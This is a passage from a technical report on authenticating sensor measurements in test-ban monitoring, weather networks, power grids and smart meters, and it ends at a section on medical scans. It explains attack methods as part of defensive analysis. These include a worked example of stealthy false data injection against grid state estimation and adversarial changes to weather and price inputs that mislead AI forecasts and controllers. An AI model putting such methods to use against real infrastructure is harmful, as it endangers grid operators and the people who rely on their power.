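WIS2 has a field for naming the organisation that first captured the data, but publishers are only recommended to fill it in, and a false name would look the same as a true one. In June 2026 the WMO also published instructions for recording the provenance of a dataset. Both can help an honest publisher document its sources, but neither protects an individual reading on its way from the instrument.

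The best opportunity to do that is the standard that WMO is drafting for the connection between a station and its national centre (WMO, 2026). The draft outline, dated 7 May 2026, covers the data format, variable names and messaging protocol, but has no section on security. Each device sends its name so that the centre can match readings to instruments, but anyone who knows the name can send it too. A station usually reports to one centre, so a shared key and a short authentication tag would be enough, as with a balloon.

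The November agenda paired this standard with a certification scheme. If certification required the tag, weather services could get it by buying certified equipment, without writing their own security specifications. The draft is only at version 0.1, and adding a tag now would cost far less than revising the standard after manufacturers have built stations to it.

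## Signed sensor data under the nuclear test-ban treaty

The International Monitoring System, a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions, has signed raw observations since the early 2000s, whereas weather services do not sign the observations they exchange through WIS2. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, sound in the air too low-pitched for people to hear, and radioactive particles and gases. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the network from Vienna.

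The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and has 187 signatories. It will enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In the meantime, a preparatory commission does the work of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) and is usually called the CTBTO itself.

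### When the host is the suspect

A country that tests a bomb in secret may have one of the network's stations on its own territory. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked for years on how to trust data from such stations. His *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) considers a host and a monitor who distrust each other, and presumes that both will cheat if they can.

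Suppose the monitor installs a seismometer on the host's land. The monitor fears that the host will alter the readings, and the host refuses to let the monitor encrypt them because the device might send out more than ground vibrations. A message authentication code (MAC) addresses both concerns, since the host can read every number but cannot change one without the monitor detecting it. But the monitor holds the key, so it could forge a record of an explosion, and the host could not prove to anyone else that the record was false.

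Simmons's answer was to chain two or more authentication channels. The monitor's device adds a tag, and the host's device adds another with a key that only the host knows. A third country could add a device as well. Each party has to trust only the device it supplied, and a forgery escapes detection only if all of them collude. However, Simmons assumed that the measuring equipment was sound and that any cheating would involve altering the data. The scheme does not detect someone shaking the ground beside a seismometer or warming a thermometer.

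The host's fear of hidden messages was reasonable. ScienceBlogs (2018) describes an American plan to move missiles among many sites, with sealed devices that would let the Soviet Union count the missiles without learning where they were. Simmons noticed that if the Soviets supplied the method for computing the authentication codes, they could hide the missiles' locations in the codes. The National Security Agency thought this would work in theory but would be easy to prevent.

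The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which the test-ban network first used, has a similar weakness. The signer picks a random number for each signature and can hide up to 20 bytes in that choice, which anyone who knows the private key can read. At one signature every ten seconds, that is about 170 kilobytes a day. A country hosting a station therefore has good reason to ask who built the signing device.

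### From the seismometer to Vienna

Chained tags suit two or three parties, but if 187 signatories shared a MAC key, any of them could forge data. Researchers at Sandia therefore recommended public-key signatures in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*.

A digitiser turns the seismometer's voltage into numbers, which the station groups into frames of no more than 30 seconds. Each frame contains a block for each sensor channel, for example one for vertical movement and two for horizontal movement. In the current format, the station can sign each block and then the whole frame. Each frame also has a running number that reveals missing or repeated frames. Radionuclide stations, which measure radioactivity, report by email. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* tested S/MIME, an existing standard for signed email, for these stations.

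The private key is stored in a security token, a tamper-resistant device that also generates the key, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). Some digitisers have a signing card built in. Otherwise the station's computer signs the data, and only locks and alarms protect the cable between the sensor and the computer.

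The data centre in Vienna checks each signature and detects events using only data that pass. Governments receive the raw data too, and their national centres can repeat the check. An intruder in Vienna could therefore delete or delay a station's data but could not change them unnoticed. The Sandia paper *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) identified the data centre as a potential single point of failure. The national checks reduce this weakness but don't remove it, because the CTBTO also issues the certificates that national centres rely on.

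NET-VISA is a machine-learning system that combines signals from many stations to work out which came from the same event. In 2025 the CTBTO's technical working group approved it as the starting point for human analysts, who produce the reviewed list of events, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If the centre still excludes data that fail the signature check, NET-VISA is a rare case of a model that works from authenticated raw observations.

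Commands to the stations also need signatures, because someone could try to hide a real signal by forging a calibration command that makes a station record a test signal at the same time.

Quantum-resistant signatures will be harder to accommodate because they are larger. An infrasound sensor takes at least ten readings a second. At three bytes per reading, a 30-second frame holds 900 bytes from each sensor, and a 40-byte signature adds about 4%. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, so signing each sensor's block separately would more than triple the traffic. A station with four sensors could instead sign all their data together every two minutes, which would add about 17% and stay within the network's five-minute limit on delay.

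### Keys made in front of witnesses

Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* is the fullest account of how such a system came about. The paper does not name the organisation, which is almost certainly the CTBTO because it monitors the air, oceans and ground worldwide for governments that distrust each other. The project began in 1999.

A team at the station generates the key pair. Its members sign a message containing the public key and send it to a key management centre, where several operators must approve the request before the certification authority issues a certificate. No one may work alone on a critical part of the system. Keys last at least five years, and under a preliminary plan the old key would sign the request for its replacement.

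The designers considered threshold cryptography, which splits a key mathematically so that a minimum number of people must combine their shares to use it. They found no practical version for DSA, and several governments insisted on DSA because they did not want to spread technology that could also encrypt. The organisation therefore enforced the minimum through procedures.

This gives countries less assurance than Simmons's chain would, because that chain required a country to trust only its own device. A country here has to trust that enough of the witnesses and operators were honest and that nobody tampered with the token before it reached the station. The advantage is that 187 countries can use one signature.

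Crawford and Chadwick found that the system placed a considerable burden on the people involved. At least six contractors had to agree on the technical details, and staff struggled with the idea of public and private keys. People who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the extra effort, while those who did not understand it tended to find the burden excessive. In April 2026 the CTBTO was still running a three-day course on generating keys and installing certificates, described in its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

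### Locks, switches and neighbours

Each station keeps its equipment in a locked vault, cabinet or building, with a switch that detects when the enclosure is opened. Stations that send continuous data include the switch's state in the data stream, and radionuclide stations send a message when it changes. Ordinary maintenance sets off the same alert, so staff compare alerts with the published maintenance plans. If someone cuts the connection to hide a break-in, staff in Vienna notice that the data have stopped.

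A switch signals that a door is open but leaves the private key in place. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) described a stricter design for other monitoring equipment, in which the housing destroys the private key when it detects tampering. With this design, a false alarm at a remote station would stop authenticated data until someone installed a new key.

Signing the data does not stop a host country from running heavy machinery near the station to drown out a small explosion. The defence is to compare the station's data with its usual background noise and with data from the rest of the network. A large explosion shakes seismometers on several continents, so a host would gain little by corrupting one of them. But a very small explosion may register only at the nearest stations, which may belong to the host.

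The CTBTO checks the accuracy of its instruments separately, by calibrating its seismic and low-frequency sound stations every year.

### What fails, and what the network costs

At the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified. According to CTBTO, a station must show that its data are tamper-proof and authenticated to be certified, so about 91% of the network should be able to send signed data. Around 2003, Crawford and Chadwick estimated that between a quarter and a third of sites were signing their data.

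The CTBTO publishes data availability, the share of expected data that arrives, but does not appear to publish how often signatures fail. The figures below combine the annual report's station counts with the 2024 results in CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

| Type of station | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
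| Primary seismic | 45 of 50 | 87.8% | 98% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 of 120 | 84.1% | not comparable (data sent on request) |
| Ocean sound | 11 of 11 | 84.5% | 98% |
| Low-frequency sound in air | 54 of 60 | 97.5% | 98% |
| Radioactive particles | 73 of 80 | 95.5% | 95% |
| Radioactive gases (at some of the particle stations) | 26 of 40 | 87.3% | 95% |

For a government that wants to know what happened on a particular day, a missing signal is a much more common problem than a forged one, and the causes are mostly mundane. In 2025 the CTBTO's communications network reached 96.6% availability against a target of 99.5%, largely because of long power cuts and maintenance at some sites. One ocean station, on Diego Garcia, needed repairs to its undersea cable. The CTBTO worked on more than 130 stations that year and made urgent purchases for 18 that had failed or were about to.

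The budget was $139.3 million in 2025 and is the same in 2026. Actual spending in 2025 was $158 million because it also drew on an earlier surplus and other funds. Budgets from 1997 to 2025 total about $3.15 billion, including $558 million for installing and upgrading stations. That $558 million is almost $1.9 million for each of the 301 stations that existed in mid-2025.

No public figure separates the cost of authentication from other costs. The closest guide is the rule for auxiliary seismic stations, under which hosts pay for running the stations, including physical security, and the common budget pays for sending and authenticating the data. The common budget's share covers a station computer and devices such as a backup power supply. If that equipment cost $20,000 per station, which is only an assumption, and lasted five years, equipping all 321 stations would cost about $1.3 million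 a year, or about 1% of the budget. The staff who manage keys, train operators and investigate alerts would cost extra.

The same rule leaves a gap because a host that might want to cheat is also responsible for the station's physical security. Poorer hosts often can't afford the upkeep. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help pay for some of these stations.

### The radiation readings at Chernobyl

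On 24 and 25 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine and seized the Chernobyl nuclear plant, radiation sensors in the exclusion zone reported spikes. The sensors belong to a Ukrainian monitoring system, not to the CTBTO. *The Mystery of Chernobyl's Post-invasion Radiation Spikes* (2023) reports spikes at 42 sensors in the zone, which covers about 1,000 square miles. One reading was 54,200 nanosieverts an hour, according to Mathers (2022). At that rate a person would reach the usual annual limit for the public, one millisievert, in under 19 hours.

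The first explanation for the Chornobyl radiation spikes was that heavy military vehicles had stirred up radioactive dust. Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023) reject this in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*. Hackaday's *How The 2022 CEZ Event Shows The Fragility Of Environmental Sensors* (2023) points out that wildfires in the zone put large amounts of contaminated soil into the air without causing such spikes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later took measurements and found no significant increase in radiation.

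The remaining explanations are a fault, interference or fabrication. IFLScience reports that some scientists suspect that unidentified Russian military equipment disturbed the sensors. *Seeing Through the Invisible* (Santamarta, 2023) reports that France's radiation safety institute attributed the spikes to a technical malfunction.

Ruben Santamarta, an independent security researcher, argues that someone probably fabricated the data showing radiation spikes at Chernobyl. Santamarta examined the sensors' hardware and software and analysed readings that another website had copied from the monitoring centre's public page (Reversemode, 2024). A later post on Reversemode (2024), Santamarta's blog, calls the spikes "plausibly fabricated" and electromagnetic interference "extremely unlikely", given the physics and the detectors' electronics. Zero Day's *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl* adds that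 Santamarta had earlier found flaws that would have let someone manipulate data from other radiation sensors.

The case against dust as the cause is strong, but the case for fabrication is weaker because it depends largely on ruling out other causes, and nobody appears to have shown publicly who inserted the data or how. Interference is also a difficult explanation because it would have had to affect dozens of sensors over a large area.

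The sensors sent their readings by one-way radio to a system that processed them for publication. If each sensor had signed its readings, investigators could have tested the rival explanations for the spikes.

| Explanation | Signatures on the spikes |
|---|---|
| Vehicles raised radioactive dust | Valid |
| Interference or a fault affected the detector | Valid |
| Interference garbled the radio messages | Invalid or missing |
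| Someone inserted false readings on the radio link or at the processing centre | Invalid, unless the forger had the sensors' keys |

Invalid signatures on complete, well-formed readings would have come close to proving fabrication. Valid signatures would have ruled out most kinds of forgery, but physicists would still have had to determine whether dust, interference or a fault explained the readings. Shared MAC keys would have provided weaker evidence, because staff at the processing centre, or any soldier who captured its computers, could have made valid tags.

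Someone outside Ukraine would also have had to keep the signed originals. Santamarta worked partly from a copy of a web page. If the IAEA, for instance, had archived the signed messages, any laboratory could have tested the fabrication claim within a few days, while the spikes were still causing alarm.

### What other sectors could copy

Outside the treaty network, signed measurements are less common, even in earthquake monitoring. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports that a Greek team could interrupt and falsify data from networked seismic sensors. The difference depends more on who sets the rules and pays than on the instruments.

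The CTBTO can impose authentication because governments agreed to it. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, hosts follow the network's security and authentication requirements and give CTBTO staff access to check equipment and communication links. But the organization's strongest power, inspecting the site of a suspected explosion, takes effect only when the treaty enters into force. Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* compares MACs and digital signatures for the data that inspectors would send from their tablets. Signatures seem the better choice, because a MAC's shared key could not settle a dispute with the government under inspection.

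Whether this system would work for weather data depends mostly on the number of stations. Hundreds of thousands of thermometers could not each have witnesses and several approving operators, but the 116 nodes through which countries publish weather data could, since the CTBTO manages more stations than that. Kiribati, Niger and Djibouti all host certified stations, which weakens the WMO's argument that cryptographic keys are too complex for some of its members. However, the CTBTO trains station operators, sends out equipment and pays for much of the upkeep, and a weather service would need similar help.

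Hospitals own their scanners, so they could copy the locked housings and signing tokens fairly easily. They could not use Simmons's scheme unchanged, because it lets every party read all the data and medical scans are private. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes an arms-control device, the Red Box, that comes closer to what hospitals need. It checks that readings come from genuine sensors and signs them. The host can then review the data and remove sensitive parts without the monitor losing confidence in the rest. A hospital could use the same principle to remove a patient's name from a scan before sending it to the maker of a diagnostic model.

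A power company measuring its own grid worries mainly about outsiders, so it would gain little from having witnesses from rival governments. Its meters in customers' homes pose a problem much closer to Simmons's, because the customer has the device on their property, wants to see what it sends, and saves money if it reads too low.

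## Electricity grid measurements and signed meter readings

Someone who falsifies readings from high-voltage substations could mislead the operators of a whole network, whereas a customer who makes a home meter read low cheats one supplier. Engineers have known since 2009 that the usual automatic checks can miss a careful forgery, in which an attacker replaces grid measurements with false ones that agree with each other. This method is called false data injection.

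### How a control room estimates the state of the grid

Meters at substations send a control room readings every few seconds of how much power enters or leaves the network at each bus (a point where lines meet) and how much flows along each line. Every reading contains a small error, and some never arrive. Software therefore looks for the state of the network that best fits all the readings, which is called state estimation.

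In this procedure the "state" is mainly a list of voltage angles, which measure how far the voltage wave at each bus is ahead of or behind the wave at a reference bus. Power flows from buses that are ahead to buses that are behind. Once the software has all the angles, it can calculate the flow on every line, including those whose meters have failed.

Engineers sometimes use a simplified model in which readings and angles obey a linear equation:

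z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the list of unknown angles and e the meter errors. H is a table of each angle's effect on each reading, calculated from the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. A standard test network with 300 buses has 299 unknown angles and 1,122 readings.

Because there are more readings than the estimate needs, the software can check them against each other. It calculates what each meter should have shown if the estimate were right, subtracts that from the actual reading, squares the differences and adds them up. A total above a set threshold means at least one reading is bad. The software then usually drops the reading with the largest difference, allowing for each meter's accuracy, and estimates again. Operators use the result to work out what would happen if a line or a power station failed, so an error in the estimate affects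 their decisions.

### Three meters on one line

Suppose three meters measure the power on the same line and show 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9 megawatts. The only unknown is the true flow, so H is a column of three ones and the best estimate is the average, 10.0. If each meter is typically wrong by 0.1 megawatts, the squared differences between untampered readings and their average add up to more than 0.06 only about one time in 20, so 0.06 is a reasonable threshold.

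| What the attacker does | Readings | Estimate | Sum of squared differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.02 | Passes |
| Adds 2 to one meter | 12.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.7 | 2.69 | Alarm |
| Adds 2 to all three | 12.0, 12.1, 11.9 | 12.0 | 0.02 | Passes |
| Adds 2 to two, cannot alter the third | 12.0, 12.1, 9.9 | 11.3 | 3.09 | Alarm |

Adding 2 to all three readings moves the estimate by 2 and leaves the differences exactly as they were. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on any network that the linear equation describes. The attacker chooses an error c for the angles and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate x̂ moves to x̂ + c, and the differences become

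(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what they were before the attack. A stricter threshold or more accurate meters would not help, because the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have passed.

The last row of the table shows the defence, in which the third meter sends its reading with an authentication tag that the attacker cannot forge. The false readings contradict it and set off the alarm. But the third meter's correct reading now has the largest difference, so software that drops the worst reading would discard 9.9, average the other two and report 12.05 megawatts with no further alarm. The control room's software has to track which readings are authenticated and keep them.

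Protecting one meter also limits the attack but doesn't prevent it. The attacker can add about 0.14 megawatts to each of the other two readings before the total reaches 0.06, which raises the estimate by 0.09 megawatts. This error is within the meters' normal inaccuracy, so it would rarely matter.

### How many meters need protection

In the example, one protected meter was enough because there was one unknown. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that, in general, protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set has one independent reading for each unknown, so the protected readings alone could determine the whole state.

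The attacker cannot change protected readings, so the rows of Hc that belong to them must be zero. If those readings are enough to determine every angle, c must be zero and there is no attack. If they leave some combination of angles undetermined, the attacker can use that combination as c without changing any protected reading.

In the 300-bus network, the company would have to protect 299 of 1,122 readings, or 27%, and in the 118-bus network, 117 of 490, or 24%. The choice of meters affects the cost because a company pays largely by the site. Liu and colleagues' test networks have a meter at both ends of every line. An engineer can pick 299 lines that connect all 300 buses without forming a loop, then colour the buses black and white so that each of these lines joins a black bus to a white one. Protecting the meters on these lines at the buses of the rarer colour covers every chosen line,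 so at most 150 of the 300 buses need protected meters.

Protecting only the minimum number of readings would be fragile. If each of the 299 protected readings arrived 99.9% of the time, all of them would arrive together only about 74% of the time, and any missing reading would make some undetected tampering possible. A company would therefore want to protect some spare meters. It could also measure some voltage angles directly with separate instruments, which would let it protect fewer ordinary meters.

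The rule also assumes that H is correct. H changes whenever someone opens or closes a line, and the control room learns of the change from switch signals that usually travel over the same links as the readings. On 14 August 2003, a regional grid coordinator in the American Midwest had no reliable estimate for much of the afternoon, initially because its software had the wrong status for one line. That was one of several failures behind a blackout that affected about 50 million people and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout was not an attack, but a forged switch signal could also give the software the wrong line status, so switch signals need authentication too.

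### What the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues found that four meters were enough for an undetected attack on each of their five test networks, which ranged from 9 to 300 buses. On the largest, an ordinary PC of the time found the four meters in about a tenth of a second. Four were enough because each network has at least one bus at its edge, connected by a single line. Shifting that bus's angle changes only four measurements, which are the power entering the bus, the power entering its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line between them. To falsify a chosen angle on the 300-bus network, attackers needed about 10 meters in most cases and at most 27, if they accepted side effects on other angles. Falsifying ten chosen angles took 55 to 140 meters.

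Attackers who can't choose which meters they control do much worse. With a random 30% of the meters, they could construct some attack about 60% of the time on the 300-bus network, but only about 10% of the time on the 118-bus network.

Attackers also need H, the matrix that relates meter readings to the state of the grid. Power companies usually keep the details of their networks secret, although Liu and colleagues noted that a commercial mapping service covered every major substation and high-voltage line in North America. Later researchers largely overcame this obstacle by working out the relationships from the readings themselves. A recent example is *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), which trains a generative AI model on past measurements from existing sensors and lets it alter only the channels that the attacker controls.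 The study used the full nonlinear equations, to which the 2009 proof does not apply. Across four scenarios, the false data evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time on average and distorted the operator's estimates of where customers were using power by an average of 22%. Detectors that learn what normal data look like therefore seem a poor substitute for authentication.

No publicly confirmed attack on a power grid appears to have used false data injection. The hackers who cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 took over the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers. For someone who already has that much access, sending commands is simpler than inventing consistent readings. False readings make more sense for an attacker who can reach a few substations but not the control room, or who wants to mislead the operators into making a mistake.

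### AI forecasts and AI controllers

AI models give attackers another way into the grid, because they use data from outside the power company. After a blackout, operators reconnect a network in stages and need a forecast of how much power each stage will draw. These forecasts use weather data, which often comes from third-party services without strong cryptographic authentication. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated an attack on this data in a local network of 123 buses, which the restoration plan divides into four self-contained sections with their own generators. The forecasting models use 72 hours of past data, including four weather variables for each hour. The attack changes only the few values that affect the forecast most.

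Altering four weather values left 81% of demand without power in the worst-hit section. Altering six left 22% without power in another, and altering eight left 1% without power in a third. The remaining section recovered fully. A standard attack that altered 72 values did no damage in the third section, so which values were altered mattered more than how many. Attackers didn't need to know the model's internal details if they could send it queries and see its outputs.

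The 81% figure reflects the restoration plan as much as the attack. At the step that failed, the falsified and true demand differed by 22 kilowatts out of about 2,840, or less than 1%. Ordinary forecasts are often wrong by more than that, so a plan with so little slack could fail even without an attack. Chao and colleagues assumed an accurate model to isolate the attack's effect. They propose holding more generating capacity in reserve for the later stages, which protects against inaccurate forecasts as well as falsified ones.

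Attackers can also target the price forecasts that energy-intensive factories use to save money by running harder when power is cheap. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, trained a model to forecast German day-ahead prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar output and from the previous day's prices. They altered these inputs to push the price forecast towards an exaggerated, inverted version of the original, so that the factory would buy at expensive hours. To make the changes harder to spot, they removed any false solar output at night. When the changes were small enough to escape a human user's notice, the factories kept about 90% of their savings from shifting production. The damage depended on the direction of the changes as well as their size. A forecast can have large price errors and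 still do no harm if it ranks the hours correctly.

The attackers in these results knew the forecasting model completely, so a real attacker would probably achieve less. The victim is also a single factory, which can compare its forecast with the published prices a day later.

An AI controller that acts directly on readings leaves less time for such comparisons. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) altered the voltage readings that an AI controller used on another 123-bus network, with 20 solar installations, and then trained versions of the controller on attacked data to make them more robust. The simpler of its two attack methods changed more than 92% of the altered readings by the maximum amount allowed. A control room could look for this pattern, but an attacker would presumably avoid it. Kortmann and Cramer cite earlier work on wind and solar forecasts in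 which such training made models more robust but less accurate.

### Standards for messages inside the grid

Since false readings can pass the statistical checks, control-room operators need evidence of where their readings came from. The main standards for this are the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 62351 series, which adds security to the protocols that power companies already use.

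Speed is the hardest constraint. When a tree falls on a line, a protective relay detects the short circuit and sends a circuit breaker a message to open. The most urgent of these messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds. The 2007 version of the relevant part of IEC 62351 prescribed RSA digital signatures, which the small processors in relays could not compute in time. The 2020 version uses message authentication codes (MACs) instead.

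Authenticating measurements inside a modern substation faces a similar limit. In a 50-hertz network, a digital instrument typically sends 4,000 messages a second, each carrying current and voltage readings. Adding a 16-byte tag to each message takes about 0.5 megabits a second. The smallest quantum-resistant ML-DSA signature would take 77 megabits a second, most of the capacity of a common 100-megabit link, and each signature would be too large for a single standard Ethernet message.

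Because the relays share MAC keys, someone who takes over one could forge messages from another. A key server also has to give every device new keys regularly. Engineers worry about this because a relay with an out-of-date key might reject a genuine message and leave a short circuit burning. Key server faults are common, unlike forged messages.

Longer links, between substations and the control room, often use DNP3, a protocol from the 1990s that is common in North America. The original version has checksums but no authentication. The 2012 edition of the standard includes an extension, Secure Authentication, that works by challenge and response. When a substation receives an order to open a breaker, it sends back a random number. The control room computes a MAC over the number and the order, and the substation acts only if the MAC is correct. An attacker can't reuse a recorded order because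 the next random number will be different.

This extension makes authentication compulsory for critical commands but optional for readings. That priority seems sensible after the attack in Ukraine, but it leaves readings open to false data injection. A company can instead run DNP3 inside an encrypted connection like those that protect websites, which covers both commands and readings. Some substations still use serial lines that carry 1,200 bits a second, on which a 16-byte authentication tag takes about a tenth of a second to send. That delay is tolerable for a reading every few seconds, but it adds up if dozens of instruments share a line.

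Synchronised phasor instruments, which stamp voltage angles with satellite time, can provide the independent check on the estimate. IEEE C37.118.2, the widely used 2011 standard for sending their data, includes only a checksum. IEC 61850-90-5, a 2012 technical report, describes how to send the same data with a message authentication code (MAC). At a typical 50 messages a second, a 16-byte MAC adds 6.4 kilobits a second per instrument, which is negligible on any modern link. The MAC does not protect the satellite time signal.

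### What the rules require

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The most relevant standard is CIP-012, which covers communications between control centres. FERC ordered its development in January 2016 and approved the first version in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-012-1* (2020). That version protects real-time data against disclosure and alteration in transit, but FERC criticised it for not addressing the loss of communication links. FERC rejected the argument by NERC and the industry's trade associations that other standards covered this well enough.

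FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-012-2* (2024) approved the second version of the standard, which requires companies to plan for losing links and restoring them. It took effect on 1 July 2026, more than ten years after the original order. ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, reminded companies of the change that day in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026).

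CIP-012 requires each company to reduce the risk of alteration but lets it choose the method, whether encryption or something else. The company has to document its method, where it applies the protection and who is responsible if two companies share a link. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, asked FERC to wait for a pilot project on encryption. FERC refused, having earlier concluded that any delay to the data would last milliseconds.

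CIP-012 applies only between control centres. It does not cover links from substations, stored data, planning data or phone calls, though other NERC standards protect data at rest in the control systems. In the three-meter example, an attacker who adds 2 to every reading at the substation does so before CIP-012 applies. The control centre then computes the wrong estimate and can send it to its neighbour over a link that fully complies with the standard.

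A newer rule, CIP-003-11, covers the smaller sites that NERC classes as low-impact. According to FERC (2026), it adds controls to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. The rule is meant to hinder a coordinated attack on many small sites, but it still allows meters at those sites to send unauthenticated readings.

FERC's cost estimates for CIP-012 are modest. For the first version, it expected 719 companies to spend $23.0 million on paperwork in the first year and $5.5 million a year afterwards. It expected each of the 590 small companies among them to spend $49,067 in the first year, with $32,016 going to paperwork and $17,051 to everything else. FERC (2024) estimated that the second version would add $25.1 million of one-time paperwork across 730 companies, or about $34,000 each, and then one extra hour of work a year.

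The European Union's network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows, Delegated Regulation 2024/1366, has been in force since 13 June 2024. It relies on risk assessments repeated every three years. Authorities use an impact index to identify "high-impact" and "critical-impact" companies, which must meet minimum and advanced controls respectively. The associations of grid operators draft many of the detailed methods, so the code doesn't specify how a company should authenticate a reading. It has a broader scope than CIP-012 because it can cover any equipment a critical process depends on. How much authentication it requires will depend on the controls that result from the assessments. Separately, the EU AI Act classifies some AI used in supplying electricity as high-risk.

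### Old substations

FERC's figures don't include the cost of authenticating field meters, because CIP-012 doesn't require it. Public figures for the cost of retrofitting a substation are scarce, and the cost depends heavily on the age of the equipment. Relays and remote terminal units, the computers that collect a substation's readings, often stay in service for 15 to 25 years. Many lack the processing power for cryptography and no longer receive software updates from their manufacturers.

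The usual workaround is to add a box at each end of the link that computes and checks the authentication tags, so the old equipment needs no changes. The tags don't protect the cable between the meter and the box, so that cable must be secured with locks and alarms, as at a seismic station.

The result on basic measurements could cut the cost considerably. If we assume a box costs $10,000 per bus to buy, install and configure, protecting all 300 buses of the test network would cost $3 million, and protecting 150 would cost $1.5 million. A company could begin with the half that closes the gap and add the rest as it replaces old equipment. Managing the keys would add a yearly cost.

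### Germany's signed meter readings

German law requires certified hardware to authenticate electricity readings at millions of customers' premises. *Smart-Meter-Rollout* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), explains that a smart meter there consists of a digital meter and a gateway that sends its readings into a communications network. The law requires a smart meter for customers who use more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year, for many homes with a heat pump or car charger, and for solar installations above 7 kilowatts.

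The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sets the security requirements and certifies the gateways. A reading takes this route:

1. The meter sends its reading to the gateway over a protected local link.
2. The gateway adds the time, signs the data with a private key in a tamper-resistant chip, and encrypts them for the company entitled to see them.
3. It sends the result over an authenticated connection, which the gateway itself opens.
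4. The recipient checks the signature and follows the certificates up to a root authority under the BSI.

Customers can check their own readings with free software called TRuDI. This addresses the customer's side of the problem that Simmons described for nuclear monitoring, because the supplier can't alter a signed reading and then insist on its version. The signature is still valid if a customer runs a wire around the meter, just as a signed temperature reading is still valid if someone heats the thermometer. A network operator can catch this kind of theft by comparing the total at the local transformer with the sum of the meters behind it, if enough customers have smart meters.

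Germany has also shown that a public-key infrastructure can grow far beyond the few hundred stations of the test-ban network. Manufacturers install the first keys and certificates in the gateways at the factory, so no witnesses have to travel. The BSI initially set strict storage and transport rules to protect the devices on their way to the customer. These rules made each installation more cumbersome, and the BSI later relaxed them.

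The law caps the combined price of the meter, gateway, installation, communication and administration, so the cost of security cannot be worked out from the ceilings. Under the ceilings from February 2025, a household that uses 6,000 to 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays at most €40 a year, and the local network operator pays up to €80 more, which it recovers from customers through network charges. At 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 8,000 kilowatt-hours spends €2,800 a year on electricity, so the full €120 equals about 4% of its bill.

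Germany's parliament passed the metering law in 2016, but the first gateway received its certificate only in December 2018. The obligation to install gateways could not start until three independent manufacturers had certified products, which took until early 2020. In March 2021 a court in Münster suspended the obligation because the certified devices did not meet all the legal requirements. A new law restarted the programme in 2023 and dropped the three-manufacturer condition.

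Metering operators had until 31 December 2025 to equip 20% of the connections where smart meters are compulsory. According to MyBusinessFuture's *Bernau Utilities Hit 20% Milestone* (2026), Germany reached 20.2%, but operators with fewer than 30,000 metering points averaged only 8.2%. According to official figures in heise online's *Smart meter rollout*, 488 of 813 operators missed the target, or 434 if voluntary installations count. Large operators raised the national average. Westnetz, for example, reached 34.8% and expected to have installed more than 380,000 devices by March 2026.

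*Smart-Meter-Rollout* (2026), from the industry association BDEW, reports a March survey in which 57% of companies had met the quota, whereas the official count implies 40%, or 47% with voluntary installations. Most respondents were small companies, which did worst in the official figures, so companies that were on schedule were probably more likely to reply. Official statistics, however, arrive late. E & M powernews' *A cumbersome reporting procedure for the rollout* (2026) notes that the figures for 30 September 2025 appeared only shortly before Christmas.

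On 27 March 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal energy regulator, opened proceedings against 77 companies that had not started installing smart meters. Heise online expects more cases and likely fines for some operators.

Operator size probably explains much of the gap. An operator needs secure systems and trained staff to administer gateways whether it has 3,000 or 300,000, and the price ceilings are the same for both. The municipal utility in Bernau, near Berlin, met the quota by hiring outside help at first and building up its own staff later. Small network operators that have to authenticate their substation readings will face the same fixed costs, with far fewer devices to spread them over.

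## Medical scans and patient monitors

Hospitals, like power companies, act on measurements that travel over their own networks. A CT scanner sends a three-dimensional image of the body to an archive, where a radiologist opens it. In 2019, researchers in Israel showed that software could add or remove tumours in a scan before the radiologist saw it.

### Tumours added and removed

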